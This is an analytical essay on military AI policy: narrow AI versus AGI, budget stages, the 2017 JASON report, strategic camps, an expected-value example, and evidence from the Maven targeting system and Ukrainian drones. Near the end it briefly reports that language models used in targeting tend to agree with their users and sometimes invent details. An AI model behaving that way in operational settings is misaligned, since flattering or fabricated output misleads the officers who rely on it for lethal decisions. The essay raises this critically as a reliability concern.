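# Should militaries field narrow AI now and pursue general intelligence on a separate timeline?

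## What do narrow AI, general intelligence and dual use mean in a defence programme?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or content to meet goals that people set. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in satellite images, forecast when an aircraft part will fail, steer a drone over the last stretch to its target and draft emails. Most of these systems do one job. Several companies are also trying to build AI that could do almost any mental work a person can do, and defence ministries have to decide how, if at all, to respond. One answer, the two-track argument, is that a military should put existing AI into service now and, on a separate and longer timeline, research or prepare for the more general kind. Judging that argument requires terms that officials, companies and journalists use loosely.

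### Four kinds of system

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. For example, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm, trained on more than 800,000 image frames, that can lock on to a fixed target without the operator in an emergency. The US Air Force uses another narrow system, PANDA, to predict maintenance needs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes both among some twenty military systems. It also shows that a narrow system can act with considerable independence. Centaur, software from the German firm Helsing that only flies and fights, has had full control of a Saab Gripen fighter in a test engagement against a second, piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. How many tasks a system can do and how much it does without a human are separate matters, though newcomers often confuse them.

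A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks it was not specifically built for. A familiar example is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then summarise, translate, write code and answer questions. The US military uses these models daily. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers such tools to all the defence department's military, civilian and contract staff. In June 2026 the CDAO announced that GAMECHANGER, a search tool for the department's own policy documents, would move to the same site, which is a small example of how the line between narrow and general systems blurs.

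Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. No armed force has announced that it has AGI, and whether any company has it depends on where one sets the threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across the same range of tasks, and it does not exist. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they are not superintelligent because they excel at only one task.

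Wood and colleagues want people to avoid the umbrella term where they can and name the system they mean. They argue that the problems of one system carry over little to the next. A single policy on "military AI" would therefore have to cover very different problems. Clearview AI's face-recognition software may match the wrong person, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Primer's software, which transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech, may misread a harmless local expression. Maintenance software can lack data on catastrophic failures, because the data is often lost with the aircraft. With Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, the worry is that officers hand over a judgement about who may die.

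This is good advice for narrow systems, but it helps less with a general-purpose model. The same model may tidy a spreadsheet in one office and rank targets in another, so you can tell almost nothing about the job from its name, and one has to name the use as well. Wood and colleagues accept that context usually matters more than the system, and leave context out only for reasons of length.

### Why the definition of AGI matters to a budget

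The annual US defence policy bill became law in December 2025. It required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of its most senior officials by April 1, 2026, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The committee must draft policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". Its report to Congress, due by January 31, 2027, must assess what resources the Pentagon will need for AI.

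The wording is ambiguous. If "existing" means existing when the law passed, the committee's remit already covers models released during 2026. If it means existing at any given moment, the remit shifts with every release and never covers a system that anyone could field. There is also no agreed way to measure "approach".

Definitions from the laboratories are firmer, but they differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale. Its "competent" level requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, as "emerging" AGI. IBM's description, which DefenseScoop used to explain the bill, is the most demanding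 because it requires AI to match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task".

The strongest models of late 2026 fail IBM's test because people still do at least one mental task better. They probably fail OpenAI's too, because much paid work is physical and the models' work on many long desk assignments falls short of a professional's. They could reasonably be rated "competent" on the DeepMind scale. They beat the median skilled adult at a very wide range of writing, programming and mathematics, but it is unclear how well they learn and retain new skills on the job.

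If Congress set aside money to prepare for AGI, the programme it funded would depend on how AGI was defined. Under the DeepMind scale, an official could spend some of the money on licences for models that staff already use, while under IBM's description all of it would go to a technology that nobody has built.

### "Super intelligence" as an official word

The US government made this harder on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the one federal law already gives for artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans,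 "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The new term therefore covers narrow AI, such as software that predicts a worn bearing.

The White House changed the term because, it said, today's leading systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence. That is a fair description of some of them, but the new term also covers all the others.

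The executive order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes, regulations, existing contracts or grants, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that until Congress adopts a definition, organisations have to manage two sets of terms that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

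The Pentagon followed on November 13 by renaming the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name.) Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marks no technological milestone and changes no regulation. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

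The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" can confuse anyone trying to work out what the Pentagon is doing. Cameron Stanley, who heads the renamed office, said its mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". Under the order's definition, he was talking about software of the kind the office already ran, but in the ordinary sense of the word, he was describing a plan to build or control a machine that outthinks humanity. In English, the space and capital letters mark the government's usage, but a Chinese translation can't preserve them because Chinese has no capitals and puts no spaces between words.

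Usage is also inconsistent inside the United States. Giella found the State Department and the Energy Department using both terms on the same pages. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier language models that are near or past the threshold of actual superintelligence, so a bill and a Pentagon press release about the same money could soon use "SI" for very different things. Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence. Any such ban now needs to define the term carefully, because the executive branch's definition would cover the maintenance software.

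### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if both civil and military users can employ it with little or no change. Sometimes the same product serves both sectors. Clearview AI built its face-recognition system from photographs scraped off the internet and later offered it to Ukraine, where the likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. In other cases the products differ but share the research behind them. Lufthansa Technik and the US Air Force each run their own maintenance software, based on similar methods. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Gamebreaker, a programme that used commercial games such as *StarCraft II* to train AI to find exploitable flaws in a set of rules. The training method, unlike the games, may carry over to a military simulation. Export controls on a product do not restrict this kind of shared research.

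Software also differs from the goods that arms control was built around. A ballistic missile has almost no civil customers, so an inspector who finds one knows what it is for. A gas centrifuge is harder to judge, since the same machine can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But centrifuges are precision machines made from specialised materials, and a weapons programme needs a great many of them, which inspectors can count and whose output they can sample. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost. If someone steals a copy, the owner still has a working model and so does the thief. The same model can summarise medical notes or, given a different instruction, intercepted radio traffic, and an inspector who examined the file would have trouble telling which job it was meant for.

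Two things limit this. First, training and running the largest models takes specialised chips, buildings and electricity, which are physical and fairly easy to locate. Second, "little or no change" understates the work many military uses require. A civilian vision model has been trained on few thermal images of camouflaged tanks, so a ministry that wants to rely on one needs its own data and tests, and a secure network to run it on.

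### From research to fielding

Fielding means giving a system to military users for real operations. The US budget divides the work before fielding, and some of the work after it, into numbered categories.

| Category | Name | What an AI project might do with the money |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study why neural networks fail on images unlike those they learned from, with no product in mind |
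| 6.2 | Applied research | Find out whether a network can recognise vehicles in thermal images |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Put a trial version on a drone and fly it at a test range |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Build a prototype and try it in realistic conditions |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineer the chosen design for production and put it through formal tests |
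| 6.6 | Management support | Pay for test ranges, laboratories and staff |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrade a system already in service |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Develop, buy and run software from a single pot of money |

The Pentagon calls the first three categories science and technology. It buys finished equipment from a separate procurement budget. A project that secures its own continuing line in the department's spending plans becomes a "program of record", and Pentagon leaders directed in 2026 that the Maven Smart System become one. Many projects end between 6.3 and 6.4. Researchers have shown that the technology works, but the services plan their spending about two years ahead and none has budgeted to turn it into a product. Other countries have the same stages under other names. Britain's Ministry of Defence grades projects by technology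 readiness level, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system that has worked in operations.

This sequence suits a missile better than AI, partly because two years is a long time for a language model. A commercial general-purpose model can also skip most of the stages. A company pays for the research, the Pentagon buys access, and the model reaches staff with hardly any military research money behind it. The department has also linked AI adoption more closely to research. In August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO, which promotes AI adoption, under the department's head of research and engineering.

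In these budget categories, the near-term track falls mostly under 6.7, 6.8 and procurement. Research towards AGI would start in 6.1 and 6.2, where budgets are smaller, results take years and most projects never become products. JASON, a panel of academic scientists that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2017 that the department keep its AGI research modest.

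## What is the argument for two separate timelines?

Supporters of separate timelines argue that narrow AI and AGI are developing at different paces. A ministry can buy software this year that finds vehicles in satellite images, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what it will take to build. If one programme had to cover both, either the software would wait for the research or the research would lose money to the forces' immediate needs. Supporters would start both at once and give each its own budget, staff and deadlines.

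Defence writers seldom make the whole case in one place, and those who come closest mean different things by the long-term track. The closest official version is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), which distinguishes "AI Now", mature technology that needs little or no adapting, from "AI Next", the generation or two after it. The ministry left AI Now largely to local teams, who could buy proven commercial products for jobs such as logistics and personnel management. It would invest in AI Next "in parallel", mostly through its central science programme, because the technical and policy risks were higher. This creates two separately managed tracks, but AI Next would cover a better drone swarm as well as AGI.

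Vikramaditya (2026), writing about India's armed forces, calls for a "dual-track response". India would deploy AI immediately in limited operational roles while building the data standards and networks that later systems will need. The longer track covers this infrastructure and does not include AGI.

Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy officer who has built and deployed more than sixty software applications, would leave building AGI to companies but wants the Pentagon to prepare for it now. He argues that AGI would make clever designs abundant. An AI might design a missile in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make the parts and fire it, so the scarce things would be laboratories, test ranges, the satellite links that carry combat data home, and factories that can switch quickly from one product to another.

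The plainest call for a military to research general intelligence itself came from the Pentagon office that commissioned JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Put together, these versions yield an argument with four premises:

1. Narrow systems are useful and dependable enough to field now.
2. AGI would matter greatly to military power, and a country that started late could not catch up quickly.
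3. A military can run the two efforts separately, so that neither delays or endangers the other.
4. The strategic cost of running both, above all a faster arms race, is smaller than the cost of not doing so.

The premise that narrow systems work is, by itself, only a reason to buy them. The case for starting on AGI now also depends on the other three premises.

### The evidence each premise needs

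The claim that narrow systems are ready is the easiest to check, because armed forces already use them, but supporters have to show it for each system separately. The evidence should come from operations and show whether units with the system do better than units without it, how much it costs, and how often it fails when an enemy is trying to make it fail. Laboratory accuracy can mislead. JASON describes an experiment in which a neural network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. An enemy tank crew would fool a camera in the same way if it could.

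There is no record yet to show how much AGI would matter to military power, so supporters need a believable account of what it would do. Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee one in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He described a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks. Mitre also said AGI "might" bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", a warning that the Washington Times (2025) highlighted.

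Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further and treats AGI as a weapon that nobody without AGI could resist. Zweibelson reasons that once a system can produce a doctoral thesis in a month, its owner can run a thousand copies, use their discoveries to improve the system, and repeat the cycle faster. One reply is Lavelle's point about factories, since a thousand theses on propulsion still need wind tunnels. Another, from Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is that even a wonder weapon would leave in place several of the limits on turning military force into political results. The United States met those limits in Afghanistan despite near-total command of the air.

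The claim about latecomers is easier to test, and the record so far gives it little support. In early 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1, using a reasoning technique that OpenAI had only recently pioneered. If a rival can follow within months, starting late puts a military only months behind. Supporters can answer that using a model also requires trained staff, secure networks and test ranges, which take years to build up. This is a good answer, but it supports Lavelle's kind of preparation more than military research on AGI.

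Supporters need evidence that a military can keep the two efforts apart in people and machines as well as budgets. Teddy Collins, who worked at DeepMind before helping to write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that a defence department has limited bureaucratic capacity to prepare for AI, so work on near-term automation may take away from preparing for far more powerful systems. The technology may also be hard to separate. Governments used to build a specialised system for each job, Collins said, but one general-purpose model can now do many of them, and offices have to pool resources to get it. Richard Danzig, the guest, replied that the government mostly runs models that companies have already trained, which takes much less computing power. The British ministry never planned to separate the two efforts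 completely. It wanted simple projects to reduce the risk of harder ones, and it gave the Defence AI Centre a role in both.

Assessing the claim about strategic harm requires comparing two futures, only one of which will happen. Supporters have to show either that rivals wouldn't speed up in response or that they would speed up anyway. The timing of the danger also matters. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on, among other things, whether the greatest risks come in the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI. If they do, a military could suffer the full harm of racing and never get AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among those arguing that a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project could backfire.

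### The JASON report of 2017

The Pentagon's Assistant Secretary for Research and Engineering asked JASON, an outside advisory panel, to look at unclassified basic research in AI and AGI. The panel heard briefings in June and July 2016, largely from academics, and reported in January 2017.

The sponsoring office already had a case for AGI research. It wrote that survey robots, planetary probes and self-driving cars did reasonably well in structured settings but adapted poorly to the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the Pentagon. Battlefields are highly unstructured, and adversaries there try to deceive the machines. The office concluded that to build agents that could cope, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". This argument is better than the usual one about a race because it gives a military a reason to want generality even if no rival wants it.

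The sponsor also asked four questions. One was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way. The panel answered, "Generally speaking, no," because progress still came one domain at a time. Asked whether machines could reason and plan in large, uncertain domains, it said they could in some, such as city driving, but nobody had achieved this by creating elements of general intelligence. It did not think anyone understood social cognition well enough to design machines that users would trust, though it saw considerable potential in systems that represent a user's goals and plans. Asked whether anyone could verify that such agents would do what people wanted, the panel said the methods were immature.

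The panel's doubts about AGI drew on the history of games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess with very fast search and a modest amount of chess knowledge. A New York Times article that year predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with search and trial-and-error learning, but it could play only Go. The panel expected this pattern to continue, with machines doing things that people thought required general intelligence and people then changing their minds about what requires it.

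The panel reviewed the Pentagon's plans at the time, which included autonomous learning systems, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and machines to help people make decisions. It found that none of them depended on future advances in AGI, and concluded that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to defence. It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI portfolio modest, since the field was not advancing rapidly, and to give significant support to systems that help people do their jobs. It also wanted the Pentagon to label and keep its operational data, give researchers shared computing, and help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline. The panel found neural networks weak on what it called the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and accountability, which it thought could block their use in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising the study that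 month, said sentient machines were a long way off and might remain fiction.

Later progress overturned the panel's central technical judgement, that the deep-learning boom would affect AGI "only modestly". General-purpose models came directly out of that boom. The panel had even described their precursor, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time, learns to predict the next word, and so builds a representation it can use to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. In 2017 this was one language technique among many, but companies then scaled up next-word prediction into today's large language models. In June 2026 the UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) described models that had gone in a few years from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence", with capabilities doubling every four months.

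Other judgements have aged badly too. The panel tied the performance of neural networks to large sets of labelled examples, but language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. It was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. In its summary, the panel blamed policy more than technology for holding them back, yet Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. In a later chapter, the panel was more careful and expected autonomous ground vehicles for the military to take at least a decade of difficult work. But it was right that cutting-edge research would increasingly require huge datasets and farms of specialised chips, which only large organisations have.

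The panel's advice still has some merit, even though its forecast was wrong. It justified a modest AGI budget by saying the field was moving slowly, which is no longer true. But a bigger budget in 2017 might well have funded the wrong research. The sponsor thought of general intelligence as knowledge acquisition, knowledge representation, reasoning and communication, and the briefings included one on cognitive architectures, an approach in which researchers design the parts of a mind and fit them together. The breakthrough came from companies that scaled up text prediction. A military that starts early on AGI may choose the wrong method, and any estimate of the years it saves has to allow for that.

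### Rival ways to divide the effort

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps. The camps disagree mainly about whether and when to expect AGI, which Webster defines as human-level intelligence.

| Camp | What it expects | What it would fund | What it would give up or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
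| Sprinters | AGI soon, with a lasting and probably permanent lead for the first country to get it | Huge data centres for training models, stocks of advanced chips, protection for key people and sites | Other long-term weapons, possibly including a new fighter and a new attack submarine |
| Marathoners | Uneven progress, one industry at a time, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever | Adoption, smaller data centres near users, batteries and power supply, work with allies and India | A slower start if AGI does come soon |
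| Skeptics | AGI decades away, if it comes at all | Ships, long-range weapons and other conventional forces, with AI only where the benefit is beyond dispute | A scramble to catch up if AI keeps advancing |

Sprinters see no need for a separate long timeline because they think the only timeline is short. Skeptics would drop the long-term track. Webster favors the marathon "for now", which is fairly close to the two-track view because marathoners could also do some "pre-sprinter activities", such as laying the groundwork for a giant government data-centre campus devoted to AGI. The advantage is that Washington could then scale its efforts up or down as evidence came in. Models have advanced a long way since August 2025, when Webster thought AGI unlikely in the near term, so by Webster's own reasoning the groundwork should be reconsidered.

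Webster thinks the skeptics take the biggest gamble, and cites a 280-fold fall between November 2022 and October 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5. That fall shows how fast AI is advancing, but it also helps latecomers, who can buy the capability of two years ago for a small fraction of the original price.

Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, would put the effort into today's AI and denies that this neglects the future. *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (Danzig, 2025) warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity, and in the ChinaTalk interview that July, Danzig explained why this couldn't wait for AGI. AI can find flaws in software, which helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. Whoever moves first gets a large but temporary advantage. A defender can patch before an attack, and an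 attacker can plant hidden access in an opponent's systems as a deterrent.

Danzig also doubts that AGI will arrive as a single event that changes everything at once. AI is "spiky", meaning it gets good at some things long before others, and officials who wait for such an event have an excuse to do nothing. In the 1990s, some members of the Joint Staff opposed vaccinating troops against anthrax because they preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Danzig brought in the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg to tell them that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

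So Danzig sees the near-term track as preparation for AGI. Officials who adopt today's systems gain expertise, practice at absorbing new technology and working relations with the leading companies, all of which they'll need whatever comes next. This weakens the case for a separate track, but not the case for starting early. Collins raised the good objection that people in government had more often seemed to think too small, saying that AI might speed up some well-defined process by 30 percent over 18 months. Danzig agreed, and attributed this to the same lack of expertise. The work itself may also be a cause, since an office that spends its days on 30 percent gains has little reason to ask what it would do if the whole process disappeared. Somebody should have the job of asking, though a small team could do it without any AGI research.

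Schmidt and Selina Xu made an economic case for adoption in a New York Times article on August 19, 2025, which New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) quotes. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI would leave the United States behind China in using the AI that already exists. American companies were building data centres that can cost more than $100 billion and offering some researchers signing bonuses of more than $100 million, though nobody knew when AGI would arrive. Chinese companies were building AI into hospitals, electric cars, home appliances and the WeChat app, and farmers were holding competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Schmidt and Xu also cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of 475 AI researchers and other respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey looks dated after another year of rapid progress, but the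 worry about adoption doesn't depend on it, because a country can have the best models in the world and still use them badly.

Schmidt and Xu's argument applies only partly to a military, because they were writing about a whole industry. The US government spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, by Webster's figures, while US private investment came to $109 billion in 2024. A modest AGI line in the defence research budget would take little money away from adoption, but it could take a lot of senior officials' attention, which is what Collins thought was in short supply.

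*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 article by two analysts that Eric Vandenbroeck's website reposted, argues that officials can keep thinking about AGI as long as pursuing it doesn't come at the expense of near-term adoption. Many supporters of separate timelines could accept that condition. The analysts add that some of the best policies serve both goals, since money for chips, research and electricity brings more advanced systems closer whether or not anyone is aiming at AGI. This shared spending makes the two timelines hard to keep separate.

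Countries with less money may feel that they can leave the long-term track alone. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024), a primer from India's Takshashila Institution, covers only narrow AI and leaves AGI to "academic discussions". That was a sensible limit for a primer in 2024, but a ministry planning forces for the 2030s would need a better reason to leave AGI out.

### A worked example

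Officials have to choose without knowing whether AGI will matter or when. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that this uncertainty doesn't excuse them from taking precautions. One way to decide is to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability and add up the results. The figures below are illustrative, and the units stand for whatever a government values.

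Suppose that there is a 0.3 chance that AGI proves decisive. If it does, each year of delay costs the country 100. An early start saves two years, and the programme costs 20 whatever happens. The expected net gain is:

0.3 × 2 × 100 − 20 = 40

On these numbers the programme is well worth having. Much of the argument's appeal is that a planner can be quite doubtful about AGI and still want to start early, because the programme would break even if the chance of AGI proving decisive were only 0.1.

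Now suppose that rivals respond to the programme by speeding up their own, and that the resulting race adds a 0.05 chance of a loss of 1,000. The loss might be a war, or an accident with a system that somebody built in a hurry. The expected cost of racing is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the sum becomes:

40 − 50 = −10

The programme now does more harm than good, even though the budget, the years saved and the chance that AGI proves decisive have not changed.

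The answer depends on the racing term, which multiplies a very large loss by a small probability that nobody knows how to measure. The country breaks even if the added chance is 0.04. It gains 10 at 0.03 and loses 10 at 0.05, and no intelligence agency could tell a minister which is right. Mistakes about the budget matter much less, because without racing the programme would have to cost three times as much to wipe out the gain.

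The example is also rather favourable to the programme, since it assumes that the early start still saves two useful years after rivals have responded. If they speed up enough to cancel the advantage, the benefit of 60 disappears and the net result is a loss of 70. Supporters can argue that the sum should include only the danger the programme adds, so if rivals would race just as hard without it, the racing term is zero and the gain of 40 remains. Supporters can also choose a less conspicuous long-term track, such as a small team that studies how AGI would affect a navy. This would probably alarm rivals less than a giant training centre, though it may also save less time.

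## What has fielding AI now delivered?

The US military's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes, is the biggest test so far of the claim that narrow AI is ready to field. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could search drone video that nobody had time to watch. In 2026 US forces relied on it during Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28. There is plenty of public evidence that people use Maven, but much less about how often it is right.

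### From sensor to strike

The name Maven refers both to a set of recognition algorithms and to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. The algorithms search images for objects, and the Maven Smart System puts their results on a map with other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the two work together.

Project Maven first brings data together. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 sources, including drone video and intercepted signals. Analysts used to consult such sources on separate systems, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven does much of the gathering for them, but putting data in one place does not correct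 out-of-date entries.

A computer-vision model then searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles the objects in its training pictures. Snow, foliage and decoys cause it the most trouble. An analyst checks the box against what other sensors have picked up in the same place. A general-purpose model (Anthropic's Claude during the Iran campaign) can summarise reports or look for patterns across thousands of detections, though such models sometimes invent details.

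Officers decide whether the target is lawful and how urgent it is. The software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or launchers that could hit the target. Someone in the chain of command approves the strike, and a drone or satellite images the damage afterwards. The danger at this stage comes mostly from people, since an officer short of time may accept the software's suggestions without question.

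The analyst's check matters more than a detector's accuracy might suggest, because most things in an image are not targets. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a search area are missile launchers, and that a detector finds 90 percent of the launchers but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. It draws 90 correct boxes and 198 wrong ones, so the share of boxes that contain a launcher is:

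90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 0.31

An analyst who accepted every box would be wrong more than two times in three.

### Faster targeting with fewer people

The most impressive figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding and firing on targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that about 20 people using Maven matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed participants and watched a development exercise, but published no scores, so outsiders can't check how the two cells compare. Some of the saving may also come from better sensors and networks since 2003, and from the engineers companies sent to work beside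 the soldiers. But even if the hundredfold figure is greatly exaggerated, the saving in staff would still be large.

Officials' claims have grown since then. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency that makes Maven's vision models, has said that the small team exceeded the 2003 cell, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths. In 2024 Probasco described 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something army leaders hoped for, and a year later Whitworth said Maven could do it. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough time to reject a box the model has drawn around a shed but not to find out who is inside the shed.

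The wartime figures are harder to interpret. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in May 2026 that forces in Epic Fury had used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days" (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). That averages 342 a day, which fits the 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) gives for the campaign after its first three weeks. But 13,000 is the total for the whole operation, not the number Maven found, and planners had probably listed many of those targets before the war.

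US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The pace of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles.

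Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours and sometimes days. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. Together those gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but nobody has published the timings. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples of what Maven had produced in Iran.

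It was more willing to discuss usage, which doesn't show whether the strikes were any better. At one point in the campaign, users went through about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. CSIS estimated that Maven had about 80,000 users that spring, which would mean 250,000 tokens each a day, as much as a heavy user who writes code with AI might need. Software agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, probably accounted for much of this usage.

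Much of the gain in speed seems to come from putting everything in one place, which needs little intelligence. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A later CSET study looked at two other jobs that similar software could speed up, ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. The main obstacle in both was getting the data, much of which sat in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets. A military that wants results soon may therefore get more from fixing its records than from buying a more capable model.

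### Accuracy in good and bad conditions

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in December 2017, a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building correctly about 80 percent of the time. But drone analysts in Somalia stopped using an early version almost at once. It judged each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked everything in view. The Maven team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help adjust it. Eventually an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, and some sceptics changed their minds. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years.

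Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where weather abruptly changes the landscape, according to Airwars. So the software may well be worse than a trained analyst at judging any one picture, and its advantage is that it can look at far more of them.

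Accuracy can also recover. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms did badly because they weren't adapted to snow or tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said the Americans gathered new satellite images and pressed companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. The improved versions began to find vehicles in the long column heading for Kyiv. Retraining required fresh images and working links to the companies' computers. The United States might have neither in a war with China, which could attack its satellites.

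JASON's 2017 warning about the reliability of neural networks still largely holds. The 18th Airborne Corps coped because developers updated the software every 90 days, a contractor tested it continuously, and soldiers switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. These measures are sensible, but they depend on somebody noticing the errors. Language models have added problems that JASON did not foresee, such as a tendency to agree with the user. JASON thought poor reliability might keep neural networks out of weapons, but armed forces have put them in weapons anyway.

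### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's attack drones provide a cleaner test of narrow AI, because each does one small job and either hits or misses. A pilot steers the drone by radio, using video from its camera. Russian jamming often breaks the link during the last stretch, when the drone is low and close to the jammers. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks it in the camera image until impact.

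The analyst Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. That is a very large saving for Ukraine, which Manson expected to build about four million drones in 2026.

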